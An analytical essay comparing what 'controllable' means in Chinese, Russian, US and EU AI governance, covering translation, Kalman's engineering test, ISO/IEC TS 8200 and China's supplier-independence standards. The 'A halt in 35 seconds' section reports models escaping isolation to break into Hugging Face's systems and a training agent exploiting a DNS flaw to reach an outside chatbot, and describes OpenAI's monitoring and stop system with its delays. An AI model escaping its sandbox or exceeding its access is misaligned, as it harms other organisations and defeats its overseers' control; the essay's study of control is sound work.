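# What "controllability" means in Chinese, Russian, US and EU approaches to AI safety

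## The documents, languages and terms being compared

Officials and engineers in China, Russia, the United States and the European Union describe acceptable artificial intelligence as safe, secure, reliable, trustworthy or controllable. These words appear in statutes, technical standards, speeches and research papers. "Controllable" has the least fixed meaning of the five. An engineer may use it to describe a machine that an operator can stop, and a minister to describe a computer chip that no foreign supplier can withhold.

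The governments agree on paper. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the UN's first resolution on AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The United States proposed it, China and 122 other countries co-sponsored it and all 193 members accepted it, though it is not binding, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). Sullivan (2024), in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, welcomed it for the White House as a step towards "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI systems". Two years later China's president, Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, told a conference in Shanghai that his government was working to make AI "safe, secure and controllable". Both phrases use "safe" and "secure", but the English alone doesn't show whether those words mean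 the same thing in Beijing and Washington, or whether "controllable" in place of "trustworthy" marks a real disagreement.

### Safety cultures

The communities that use these terms have their own ideas of what safety is, and such a set of ideas is usually called a safety culture. Experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) coined the phrase in 1986, in their report on a review meeting about the Chernobyl accident. It came into wide use before anyone had settled its meaning. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the same group defined it as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which gives nuclear safety the attention it deserves, ahead of everything else. The definition covered legislators, regulators, plant designers and researchers as well as control-room staff. *Safety culture*, by Ukraine's nuclear operator Energoatom, lists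 the lack of such a culture among the causes of the accident.

Britain's rail safety body, RSSB, still knows of no universal definition of safety culture. Its *What is safety culture?* offers several, including one from the psychologist Nick Pidgeon, who describes it as a "constructed system of meaning" through which people understand hazards. Pidgeon's definition suits AI best because it makes vocabulary part of safety. In this sense, a safety culture is the shared habits, institutions and words that a community uses to decide what counts as safe. In AI, that community consists of regulators, engineers and researchers.

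The IAEA's experts warned that everyone shown a description of good safety culture would answer, "But this is what we do already", and the same difficulty applies to AI. To address this, the experts attached a long list of questions that an organisation could ask itself.

No country has only one such culture. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) describes how, at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, the laboratory director Wen Gao called artificial general intelligence a distant possibility, while Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Bowen Zhou, head of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab, argued for an urgent shift of research towards safety. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, compares two rival AI laws drafted by Chinese legal scholars, one centralised and precautionary, the other tiered and easier on innovation. The US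 military wants AI to be "governable", but the civilian National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does not include that word in its list of trustworthy traits. In Russia, company staff write some of the legal literature. *What is "Regulatory Path" for Russia?* (2025), which analyses how the country regulates AI, is by Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, who all work for Sberbank, a bank that builds its own AI models.

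### Laws, standards, frameworks and research papers

How much weight a word carries depends on the kind of document it appears in. Legislatures pass laws, and the state can punish those who break them. The EU's AI Act is a law, and Russia enacted a law on developing AI technologies in July 2026. The lower house passed it on 8 July (State Duma, *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России*, 2026), and the president signed it later that month (Interfax, *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies*, 2026). Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, count only 13 articles and expect the first detailed rules under the law in autumn 2026.

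China had no comprehensive AI law when Wang and colleagues wrote. They rank Chinese rules in four tiers, from highest to lowest: laws of the National People's Congress, administrative regulations, departmental and local regulations, and "normative instruments". The rules written specifically for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI are in the third tier, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them.

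A technical standard fixes terms, tests or requirements in more detail than a legislature would. Companies must follow a mandatory standard and may ignore a voluntary one, but ignoring it can cost them. In China, Wang and colleagues explain, a company that follows a "recommended" standard can gain a presumption that it complies with the law, or at least useful evidence in court. They liken this to the EU's harmonised standards, which work the same way under the AI Act. The bodies that matter most for AI are these:

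| Body | Where it works | What it writes | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the standards organisations ISO and IEC | Worldwide, through national standards bodies | International AI standards, including a vocabulary | Voluntary, unless a state or a contract requires them |
| Standardization Administration of China (SAC) and its committee TC260 | China | National standards; TC260 also writes policy frameworks | Some standards mandatory, most recommended |
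| Rosstandart | Russia | National standards, with the prefix GOST R | Mostly voluntary; laws and contracts can require them |
| NIST | United States | Measurement methods and risk guidance | Voluntary |
| JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC | European Union and neighbours | Standards to support the AI Act | Voluntary, with a presumption of conformity for harmonised ones |

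TC260, the committee that drafts technical definitions of "safety", answers to two bodies. Its full name, given in AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, is National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity of SAC, so it formally belongs to the standards administration. But *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) places it under the CAC, which polices online speech, and finds that control over politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far.

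Policy frameworks, such as TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, set out principles and risks without binding anyone. Sheehan and Singer expect the Chinese system to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the American one. Four months after the first version of its framework, TC260 published a draft map of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after the second version, it was looking for organisations to help draft a standard on grading risks. A vague adjective in a Chinese framework therefore deserves more attention than the framework's lack of legal force suggests.

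The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) put terminology first among the general standards in its draft plan, *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024). It also wanted Chinese participation in at least 20 international standards by 2026. Researchers have more freedom over terminology, since each paper can define "alignment" differently.

### What happens in translation

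English speakers tend to use "safety" for accidents and "security" for attacks. Chinese has one ordinary word for both, 安全 (*anquan*), and Russian has one, безопасность (*bezopasnost*). Sheehan notes that *anquan* in Chinese AI policy can refer to extreme risks from AI, the cybersecurity of a model or the screening of politically sensitive text. He translates ambiguous uses as "safety/security".

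The UN resolution is useful for comparing these words because official translators had to find an equivalent for every English term. The Chinese version, the UN General Assembly's *抓住安全、可靠和值得信赖的人工智能系统带来的机遇，促进可持续发展* (2024), uses 安全 for "safe" in the title and for "security" in a clause on the physical security of AI systems. The Russian version, *Использование возможностей безопасных, защищенных и надежных систем искусственного интеллекта* (2024), uses безопасность and its adjective for the same two meanings. Russian lawmakers use the noun even more broadly in their AI bill. One sentence, as summarized in Moskva News Agency's *Госдума одобрила законопроект о поддержке развития ИИ*, allows special rules for the безопасность of the state, the public and road traffic.

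German and Spanish also use one adjective for both "safe" and "secure". The German title of the UN General Assembly's resolution, *Nutzung der Möglichkeiten sicherer und vertrauenswürdiger Systeme der künstlichen Intelligenz* (2024), uses *sicher*, and the Spanish title, *Aprovechar las oportunidades de sistemas seguros y fiables de inteligencia artificial* (2024), uses *seguro*. The AI Act has equal force in both languages, so the ambiguity exists within the EU too.

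"Reliable" is translated less consistently. The usual Chinese word is 可靠 (*kekao*), which the UN's translators used both for "secure" in the title and for "reliable" in the explanation that follows. The Russian translators used защищённый ("protected") for "secure", but надёжный (*nadyozhny*) for both "trustworthy" and "reliable", so the Russian definition of trustworthy AI is partly circular. The English and Russian texts explain that such systems *are* human-centric, reliable and so on, while the Chinese says they *must* be (必须), which turns the definition into a requirement.

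Xi's Shanghai speech was translated in the other direction, from Chinese into English. In *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系*, Xi (2026) promised AI that is 安全、可靠、可控, literally "safe (or secure), reliable, controllable". The official English has "safe, secure and controllable". The translators may have split 安全 into two English words and dropped 可靠, or they may have taken 可靠 to mean "secure", as the UN's translators had. Either way, the English version lacks "reliable" and has a second word in common with the White House. Ben Murphy, an American translator, kept all three terms in his English version of an earlier Xi speech, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), which has "safety, reliability, and controllability".

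可控 (*kekong*) combines "can" and "control" and, like the English "controllable", leaves out who does the controlling. It does not appear in the Chinese text of the UN resolution, where the closest phrase is 人类监督 ("human oversight").

Russian has separate words for two meanings of the English "control". Управление (*upravlenie*) means steering or running something, and the UN's translators used it for both "governance" and "management". Контроль (*kontrol*) looks like "control" but usually means checking or inspection. The title of Russia's 2020 statute on state inspections includes контроль, followed by надзор ("oversight") in brackets. The English "controllable" may therefore stand for either управляемый, something a person can steer, or контролируемый, something a person can monitor but not necessarily steer.

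Chinese researchers use 对齐 (*duiqi*, "to line up") for "alignment", which is also the word for aligning text on a page. The English word also has an engineering sense. In the translated MIIT plan, "modal alignment" means matching text, images and sound, and does not refer to values.

Some observers suspect that the shared vocabulary hides different aims. Alex Colville of the China Media Project cites a pledge on 人工智能安全 that Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024. The English version used the phrase "AI safety and security", and some Western analysts read the pledge as a sign of shared concern about catastrophic risk. But 10 of the 17 signatories also contributed to Chinese standards that list 31 safety risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Colville concludes that the pledge is primarily about political security.

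The inference is plausible but indirect, since a company can help write censorship rules and still worry about losing control of its models. Sheehan has evidence for both readings. He finds that for years, senior officials who called for "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" AI seemed to mean national security and sovereign control. But when the party leadership called for oversight of AI safety in July 2024, it placed this alongside food safety, drug safety and disaster relief, and dealt with AI-generated content in another section. Because the same noun was used in both senses, readers have to work out its meaning in each document.

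### Four questions for every definition

"Controllable" can mean different things depending on who has control and what they use it for. Suppose a lift has a stop button in the cabin for passengers and a key switch in the basement for the building's owner, and the manufacturer can halt it over the internet. All three can truthfully call the lift controllable. A passenger means that she can stop it if something goes wrong, so as not to get hurt. The owner can also use his switch against passengers, for example to keep strangers off the top floor. The manufacturer may halt the lift because a cable is worn or because the owner has not paid. An owner who worries about being cut off over an unpaid bill will ask for a lift that the manufacturer cannot stop, and he will call that lift controllable too, even though there is one fewer way to stop it.

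The approaches disagree about who holds control, over what, against whom or what, and for what purpose. A definition need not answer all four questions. The international standard, for example, specifies only that the controller can be a human or another external agent. When US and Chinese experts later compared their glossaries, they also had to examine what similar-looking terms meant.

In the speech reported by Xinhua, Xi referred to two kinds of control a few paragraphs apart. He first called for an "autonomously controllable" (自主可控) system of AI hardware and software, with high-end chips among the technologies to master. Here China would control the chips and code. The stated purpose is self-reliance, which implies that the threat comes from foreign suppliers. He then asked for AI itself to be controllable, in a passage on risks, laws and emergency response. There the danger comes from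 the technology, and Xi did not say who would control it.

TC260's Framework 2.0 calls for a control system that leaves the final decision with "humans" but doesn't specify which humans. Sheehan and Singer indicate that this means the party when they describe its fear that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control".

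## Controllability as the ability to intervene: the international standard

Engineers used "controllable" as a technical term for decades before governments applied it to AI, and their definitions also often left out the controller. The best-known definition comes from the Hungarian-American engineer Rudolf Kalman, who around 1960 called a machine controllable if an input can steer it to any state.

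### Kalman's test and the car makers' scale

Kalman described a machine by a list of n numbers, its state x. In a linear system, the simplest kind, the state changes according to this equation:

x' = Ax + Bu

Here x' is the rate at which the state changes and u is the input. The matrix A describes how the system behaves without input, and the matrix B describes how the input acts on it. The system is controllable if some input can take it from any starting state to any chosen state in finite time.

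An engineer can check this without trying any inputs. She multiplies B by A repeatedly and joins B and the results into one matrix, [B, AB, ..., A^(n-1)B]. The system is controllable exactly when this matrix has rank n, meaning that its columns point in n independent directions. The columns of B are the directions in which the input pushes the state immediately. The columns of AB are the directions that the push reaches a moment later through the machine's own behaviour. She can stop at A^(n-1) because every higher power of A is a combination of the lower ones, so it adds no new direction.

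Two small systems show the difference. The first is a one-kilogram cart on a frictionless track. Its state is its position and speed, and the input is a push. The second is a pair of separate rooms that share one heating dial. Its state is the two room temperatures, in degrees above the outside air. Both rooms lose heat at the same rate.

| | Cart | Two rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of A | (0, 1) and (0, 0) | (−1, 0) and (0, −1) |
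| B | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| AB | (1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Rank of [B, AB] | 2 | 1 |
| Controllable | Yes | No |

A push directly changes only the cart's speed, but the speed then changes the position, so the operator can reach any combination of the two. To move the cart one metre and leave it standing still, she pushes it forward with a force of one newton for a second, then backward with the same force for a second. In the rooms, AB is B with the sign reversed, so she can use the dial to warm both rooms or let both cool, but it doesn't affect how fast the gap between them shrinks. A gap of four degrees falls to about one and a half after one unit of time.

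If the second room loses heat twice as fast, AB becomes (−1, −2), the rank rises to 2 and the system is controllable in Kalman's sense. The operator can now bring the rooms to any pair of temperatures, but she usually can't hold them there, because any constant setting of the dial leaves the second room half as far above the outside temperature as the first. Kalman's definition requires only that the system can reach every state, and it assumes an input of unlimited strength. It also doesn't specify who or what supplies the input u, which could come from an operator, a thermostat or a saboteur.

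Car makers attach the word to people. Under ISO 26262, the international standard on the safety of vehicle electronics, engineers imagine a fault, such as a steering motor that pulls to one side, and ask whether the driver or others involved could react in time to avoid harm. They grade the answer on a scale that runs from easy to hopeless:

| Class | Meaning | Usual yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | The fault is at most a distraction |
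| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% of drivers would avoid harm |
| C2 | Normally controllable | At least 90% would |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Fewer than 90% would |

The class helps determine the safety requirements. For a life-threatening fault in an everyday driving situation, C1 leads to the integrity level ASIL B, C2 to ASIL C and C3 to ASIL D, the strictest. A manufacturer may therefore build a system that drivers could not control if it failed, but it must do much more to prevent the failure. Kalman did not specify who exercises control or for what purpose. In ISO 26262, the people present exercise it to prevent injury to themselves and others.

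### Two conditions for an AI system

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, defines controllability in its vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). Controllability is the property of an AI system that lets a human or another external agent intervene in the system's functioning. The vocabulary defines reliability separately, and a system can have either property without the other.

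The vocabulary also reserves "autonomous" for a system that can change its own goal or intended domain of use without external intervention, control or oversight. A driverless taxi that picks its own route but cannot change its purpose is only "automated". A system that operates under outside constraint is "heteronomous", the opposite of autonomous.

SC 42 built a 34-page framework on this definition in April 2024, under the title ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). Its number is TS 8200. "TS" stands for technical specification, a type of document that ISO and IEC use when a subject is still too unsettled for a full International Standard. It gives two conditions under which an AI system can be controllable:

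- The system can show its state to a controller, well enough for the controller to control it.
- The system can accept and execute the controller's instructions, and these change its state.

The visibility condition is related to "observability", which Kalman treated as a separate property from controllability. The condition on instructions is much weaker than Kalman's controllability, because an instruction has to move the system from one state to another, but the controller doesn't have to be able to reach every state. A model whose only command is to stop can satisfy both conditions. TS 8200 also provides for levels of controllability, so the two conditions are presumably a minimum.

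The visibility condition can be hard to meet. The standard treats a state as a stage of operation and advises designers to define states that matter to the system's task, last long enough to test, and are visible to qualified people through logs or debugging tools. "Running", "paused" and "terminated" easily meet these criteria. A state such as "looking for a way onto the internet" matters far more for safety, but a large language model has no direct indicator of it. The model's internal parameters are continuous numbers, so somebody has to decide which patterns in them count as one state.

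### From control points to loss of control

A robot that carries medicines around a hospital illustrates the remaining terms. It sends its position and speed to a nurse's tablet and to the manufacturer's service desk. Its *control points*, the parts of its interface where someone can apply a control, are a red button on its body, a pause function on the tablet and a receiver for the service desk's radio signals. A *span of control* is the subset of these that serves a particular purpose. The span for stopping the robot includes all three, while the span for changing its route may include only the receiver.

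Suppose the robot gets stuck and a technician at the service desk takes over from the nurse. The technician *engages* control when she takes over a set of control points, and *disengages* when she releases them. The change from nurse to technician is a *transfer of control*. TS 8200 defines a transfer as only a handover, which does not itself involve applying any control, so the robot need not move. The distinction is useful because a handover can go wrong before anyone touches a control, for instance if the nurse and the technician each believe that the other is in charge. TS 8200 asks designers to remove or reduce such uncertainty for both the machine and the person.

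Each intervention has a *cost of control*, made up of the resources it uses and its effects on the surroundings. Halting the robot takes time, and the halted robot may block a bed being taken to the operating theatre. A designer who considered only how quickly the robot stops would miss this effect.

The robot is in an *out of control state* when it can't listen for feasible instructions or can't execute them. SC 42 lists causes including interrupted communication, lack of resources, security problems and "system defection", which presumably means a defect. The definition concerns the loss of a channel, whether or not anything bad has happened yet. If the robot enters a lift that blocks its radio and its red button is broken, it is out of control even if it goes on delivering the right medicines to the right ward.

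The wording fits less well when a system receives a stop command and is able to carry it out, but doesn't. Both the conditions for controllability and the definition of an out of control state depend on what a system *can* do, so this case doesn't clearly fit either. The definition of a safe state has a similar gap. A safe state must not have or lead to "unwanted consequences or loss of control", but the list of definitions doesn't specify whose wishes determine what is unwanted. It does, however, count an uncertain state as unsafe.

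ISO/IEC divide controllability testing into verification and validation. In ordinary engineering usage, verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks it against what people need in real use. For the hospital robot, a functional test would check that it stops when someone presses the button, and a non-functional test might measure how many seconds it takes. Validation would check whether a tired nurse can stop it in a crowded corridor. The tests should also cover the handover design, since a working stop button doesn't help a nurse who doesn't know that she is now responsible for stopping the robot.

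Even among standards bodies, "control" has several meanings, which TS 8200 lists. In SC 42's guide to AI risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, it means an organisation's ability to influence or restrict activities that it has identified as sources of risk. A company could have strong control in this sense, through committees and approval forms, but no means of stopping its model. The report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469, uses the word both for managing risk and for controlling equipment, and only the second meaning matches TS 8200. The quality standard ISO/IEC 25059 classes "user controllability" as part of usability. The term identifies the user as the controller, but the standard emphasises the interface rather than the functions behind it.

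### "Who or what is in charge"

TS 8200 describes what controllability features are and how they work, but its introduction states that it "does not presuppose who or what is in charge of the controlling". This is the most important sentence in the document for a comparison of governments.

SC 42 treats a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that implements the AI and one that implements the controllability, and counts the second as the external agent. "External" therefore means outside the AI component. The controller can be another piece of software, and it can be part of the same product or run by the company that sells it.

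Suppose a company offers the same AI assistant in three countries. In Canada every user can stop it with a button, in Brazil only the developer's staff can, and in Ruritania, an imaginary republic, only an official at the ministry of information can. Each version reports its activity to whoever can stop it and halts on their command, so all three meet both conditions equally well.

If the assistant starts sending a user's private files to a stranger, the Canadian user stops it herself, while the Brazilian user reports the problem and waits for the developer. The Ruritanian user depends on an official who may not care about her files. That official may also halt the assistant when it tells her where a banned protest will take place, which is when she most wants it to keep working. An assessor who measured only how quickly the assistant can be stopped could still rate Ruritania the best of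 the three, if the ministry's switch were the fastest.

SC 42 defines a controller as an "authorized human or another external agent", which rules out a thief who has stolen a password but not the ministry, since Ruritanian law authorises only the ministry.

Part of this neutrality entered during drafting. AI Standards Hub (2024), a British catalogue of AI standards, reproduces an earlier statement of purpose in its entry for TS 8200, in which external control aimed to get systems "to behave as intended and within functional safety limits". The published introduction omits that phrase and adds the sentence about who or what is in charge. The drafters also widened the group whose safety controllability supports from "end-users" to "users and other persons". Part of the old aim remains later in the published document, where an external agent can ensure that the system "behaves as expected".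 Those expectations are presumably the agent's, including when the agent is a ministry.

The standard's neutrality about who should have control is defensible in a document for every kind of organisation, from a hospital to an army. An engineering committee has no mandate to decide whether a patient, a doctor or a health minister should be able to stop a hospital's robot. The standard describes controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight, a term the EU AI Act also uses, and leaves others to decide which people should have control. But a government that meets the standard has shown only that somebody can intervene in its AI systems.

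It is also unclear which country proposed the document. AI Standards Hub dates the start of the project to August 2021 but does not name a proposer. The American standards institute, ANSI, was the secretariat for ISO/IEC's 2023 draft, but a secretariat does administrative work for all members, so ANSI's role is not evidence that the United States proposed the document. We therefore cannot attribute the neutral wording or the choice of subject to any one government on this evidence.

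National bodies have since adopted both texts. Britain's standards body, BSI (2022), published the vocabulary as a British standard. The European standards organisations adopted it as EN ISO/IEC 22989 in June 2023, and BSI (2023) reissued it in that form. Members of those organisations must publish a European standard nationally and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Russia has adopted the vocabulary too. TS 8200 has a British edition, from BSI (2024), and a Canadian one, which the AI Standards Hub catalogue lists as *CSA ISO/IEC TS 8200*. All these bodies have accepted a definition of controllability under which the controller can be anyone with authorisation.

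### A halt in 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's own controls. OpenAI had tightened its rules after an incident in July, in which its models escaped their isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. One of the new measures is a central stop system for research work. According to a separate account of the system, OpenAI's *Control Room*, model output ends no more than 35 seconds after a decision to intervene.

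The Chinese news site ifeng describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model being trained. When it finds a possible problem, it can raise an alert or pause the job itself. The monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions temporarily, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request until service returns.

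In the terms of TS 8200, the permission check is the control point, the stop order is the instruction, and the move from running to stopped is the change of state. The 35 seconds are an upper limit on the time between instruction and result, which is one part of the cost of control. The controller may be an employee or the monitoring model, which illustrates "who or what".

The design also deals well with one route to an out of control state. The model stops if it loses its connection to Control Room, whereas the hospital robot keeps moving after a lost connection and nobody can stop it. The halt also does not depend on individual researchers remembering to build a stop function into their programs, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's document.

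The figure doesn't include the time before the order to halt. The technology site TechSpot reports that OpenAI has separate targets for that period. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and staff must pause the activity if they can't rule out a breach within another 30 minutes. A model could therefore run for an hour and 35 seconds after detection within these targets, with the halt taking about 1% of that time.

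Intervention took longer in a real case on 20 September, when an AI agent in training found a flaw in the configuration of its environment's DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. If most of that time went on deciding what to do, a faster switch would have saved little. In that case, the weak point was the visibility condition, because the controller had a signal but not yet a clear enough picture of the system's state to act on.

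Control requires computing power as well as time. TechSpot cites an estimate that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. Monitoring makes it possible to give an order at all, and the 35-second figure doesn't include the computing power it uses either.

The 35-second figure is also limited in scope. Control Room handles research work, while the public services have their own shutdown arrangements. Only OpenAI staff can use it, so a customer, a hospital or a foreign regulator gains nothing directly from its speed. The figure is good evidence that OpenAI can intervene in its own research, but it is not evidence about anyone else's control.

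### Stopping a system and getting what one wants

A successful halt stops the model's output, but it may not give the controller what she wanted. If an agent has already sent an email or broken into another company's server, stopping it won't undo that. The halt also ends any useful work the agent was doing.

For this reason, some researchers reject intervention as the core of control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They note that a farmer who cannot cook will go hungry even after a good harvest, and that political parties and school teachers can be in control without the physical means of intervention that engineering definitions assume.

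Intervention is only one part of their account. In their view, a person or group in control must be able to set goals and change them later, and must have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The person or group also needs enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and the parts of the system it relies on must pursue goals that fit its own. Control Room speeds up intervention, the last step of the loop. The delay in the September incident occurred somewhere between sensing and intervening.

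Either kind of control can exist without the other. A hospital that can stop its delivery robot at any time may have no porters to carry the medicines once the robot has stopped, so patients go without. Another hospital may be unable to interrupt its robot but have enough porters to deliver the medicines whatever the robot does. Chin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to humanity as a whole, which they think could keep control of the things it cares about without direct control over AI systems. It could also lose control of those things through disruption alone, without any AI taking over.

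A standard built on their definition would be very hard to test against. An inspector can time a halt, but would struggle to measure whether a population reliably achieves its goals, or to separate the effect of an AI system from that of other events, such as a bad harvest. TS 8200 avoids this problem by setting less demanding requirements.

However, the broader definition has an advantage for comparing governments, because nobody can apply it without saying whose goals count. The Ruritanian ministry controls the assistant in both senses, since it can stop the system and the assistant stays silent about protests, as the ministry wanted. The user there has neither kind of control. The Brazilian user can't stop her assistant either, but she may still get what she wants from it if the developer's aims are close to hers, or if she is free to switch suppliers when they aren't.

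## Controllability as independence from suppliers: China's technology security rules

For more than a decade, Chinese officials have also used "controllable" to describe a customer's independence from its suppliers. In this older sense, a bank's server is controllable if its manufacturer can't read the bank's data, operate the server from abroad or exploit the bank's need for updates. This sense has little to do with how the server responds to commands from the bank's own staff, such as a command to shut down.

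The usual phrase is 安全可控 (*anquan kekong*), "secure and controllable". The State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 36630.1-2018* (2018), a recommended national standard that took effect in April 2019, gives the official definition. Four companion parts cover processors, operating systems, office software and general-purpose computers. TC260, the committee that also writes China's AI safety frameworks, oversaw the series. The national standards library's entry for *GB/T 36630.5-2018* (2018) lists all five parts as in force.

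### Three rights of the user

By this definition, an IT product is secure and controllable if it protects three user rights. "Product" covers hardware, software, systems and services, including automatic control equipment.

| Right | What the user decides | What the supplier must not do |
|---|---|---|
| Data control | What happens to its own data | Obtain the data in any form without authorisation |
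| Product control | How its own product runs | Control or manipulate the product over the network without authorisation |
| Product selection | Which products it uses | Exploit the user's dependence, for example by ending reasonable security support, forcing updates or maliciously cutting off supply |

This answers two of the questions that the international standard leaves open: the user holds control, and holds it against the supplier. The user may still agree to remote maintenance or let the supplier collect error reports, because the first two prohibitions cover only unauthorised actions by the supplier.

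The rights are vulnerable at different moments. A supplier can misuse data at any point from collection to destruction, so the product must handle data only in the ways the supplier has declared. Threats to product control can start much earlier, for instance when someone builds in a hidden remote-access function at the factory. The right to choose products depends more on the supply chain and on the services a user needs after purchase.

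### How assessors score a product

The user applies for an evaluation, and the assessors then ask the supplier for samples, documents and other evidence. They examine three areas:

- **Development and production.** For operating systems, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 36630.3-2018* (2018) lists transparent design, reproducibility, the supplier's ability to develop key technologies, and how well the product fits the surrounding security ecosystem.
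- **Supply chain.** Assessors look at whether the supplier can keep delivering, which includes the state of its core team. They also check whether its core components are themselves secure and controllable, and whether it can trace each link in a stable supply chain.
- **Operation and maintenance.** Service must be timely, orderly and sustainable, and the supplier must follow rules when it handles the user's data.

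Some products must pass a "priority item" before assessors consider the other indicators, and a product that fails it scores zero. For processors, the priority item in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 36630.2-2018* (2018) is intellectual property, which the supplier must lawfully own or have the right to use, so licensed designs can pass. A processor scores zero if a court has found that it infringes someone's rights and the supplier has not dealt with the matter properly. This makes sense as a test of secure supply, because a court can order an infringer to stop selling. Operating systems and office software have no priority items.

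The product parts exclude security functions and security performance from the score, so a processor could do well and still be easy to attack.

### A robot that every nurse can stop

Suppose a hospital in Chengdu buys the medicine robot from the previous section from a foreign manufacturer. Nurses can stop it with the red button, and it reports its position to their tablets, so it meets both conditions of TS 8200. Two years later, the manufacturer triples the price of its support contract and refuses to send security updates until the hospital pays.

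The robot still stops on command, but the manufacturer has now exploited the hospital's dependence, which violates the right of product selection. Assessors would presumably lower the robot's scores for continuous supply and service. They would not give it zero, because no priority item is involved.

Under TS 8200, the radio receiver that connects the robot to the manufacturer's service desk is one more control point, while an assessor applying the Chinese standard would want to know whether the manufacturer can use it to reroute the robot without the hospital's permission. If the hospital removes the receiver, it reduces that risk but has one fewer way to stop a runaway robot.

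Suppose a rival manufacturer discloses its design, guarantees ten years of spare parts and collects no data, but its robot often fails to stop when the stop button is pressed. The robot could score well in China, because the indicators there concern the supplier's conduct and capacity. Under the international standard, it would be barely controllable.

The case is harder if the first manufacturer wants to send updates but its government forbids it. A company that obeys an export ban is not obviously interrupting supply "maliciously". But assessors also rate the stability of the supply chain, which a ban threatens whatever the manufacturer intends.

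### The dispute over bank computers

The idea is older than the standard. On 22 May 2014 China's internet office announced a review of the "security and controllability" of important technology in systems that affect national security or the public interest. The legal scholar Ma Ning writes in *国家网络安全审查制度的保障功能及其实现路径* that the review was meant to prevent suppliers from illegally controlling, disrupting or shutting down users' systems, or taking their information. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, had recently disclosed that American spies planted code in US technology exports, according to the news report *China suspends bank technology rules that sparked worry*.

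The first major test of these rules was in banking. In September 2014, the China Banking Regulatory Commission and three other departments told banks to use secure and controllable technology, and more detailed guidelines followed in December. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons describes the aim as protecting information security in banking and, more broadly, China's financial security. Banks were to buy such products for up to 75% of their systems by 2019. Suppliers had to file their source code, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRC banking regulators impose tougher IT security rules on Chinese banks* (2015). Out-Law News (2015) cited press reports that the authorities also wanted encryption keys.

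Foreign companies saw the rules as protectionist. In its *Joint EU Industry Letter China Banking Regulation*, the German industry association Bitkom expected the 75% target to shut foreign firms out of the banking market "almost without exception". American, European and Japanese trade groups asked for a suspension, and President Obama raised the guidelines with Xi, as the lawyers Chen, Han and Zhang recount. In principle, a foreign product could qualify if its maker opened the source code to Chinese inspectors, but that code may be a software company's most valuable secret.

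China's foreign ministry replied that many countries had information security rules, and that regulators were amending the bank rules after hearing from various parties. The banking regulator suspended them in April 2015. East & Partners' *CBRC may delay foreign technology rules* (2015) described them as delayed, not cancelled. Later that year, officials called in Cisco, IBM and Microsoft to discuss bringing them back, according to a Reuters story in Finextra's *China revives controversial bank procurement rules*.

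Some provisions of the 2018 standard look like a response to these complaints. The indicators must be non-discriminatory, and assessors must apply the same scoring rules to similar products and respect the supplier's intellectual property. These provisions have not satisfied Washington. The US Trade Representative's *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026) still has a separate section on "Secure and Controllable ICT Policies". The office's latest intellectual property report also lists these policies among its concerns, according to China IP Law Update's summary, *China Retains Priority Watch List Status in USTR's 2026 Special 301 Report* (2026).

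### A stricter term: independent and controllable

安全可控 ("secure and controllable") is a weaker requirement than 自主可控 (*zizhu kekong*, "independent and controllable"), though critics and officials often treat the terms as interchangeable. CIIPA, a Beijing alliance for the protection of critical infrastructure, defines both in *Autonomous and controllable cybersecurity technology* (2024), a draft guide to software testing. It takes its definition of "secure and controllable" from the national standard. An "independent and controllable" product must meet secure-and-controllable standards and must not depend on outside countries or companies for core technology, materials, parts or production processes. By these definitions, a foreign processor can be secure and controllable for a Chinese buyer but can hardly be independent and controllable.

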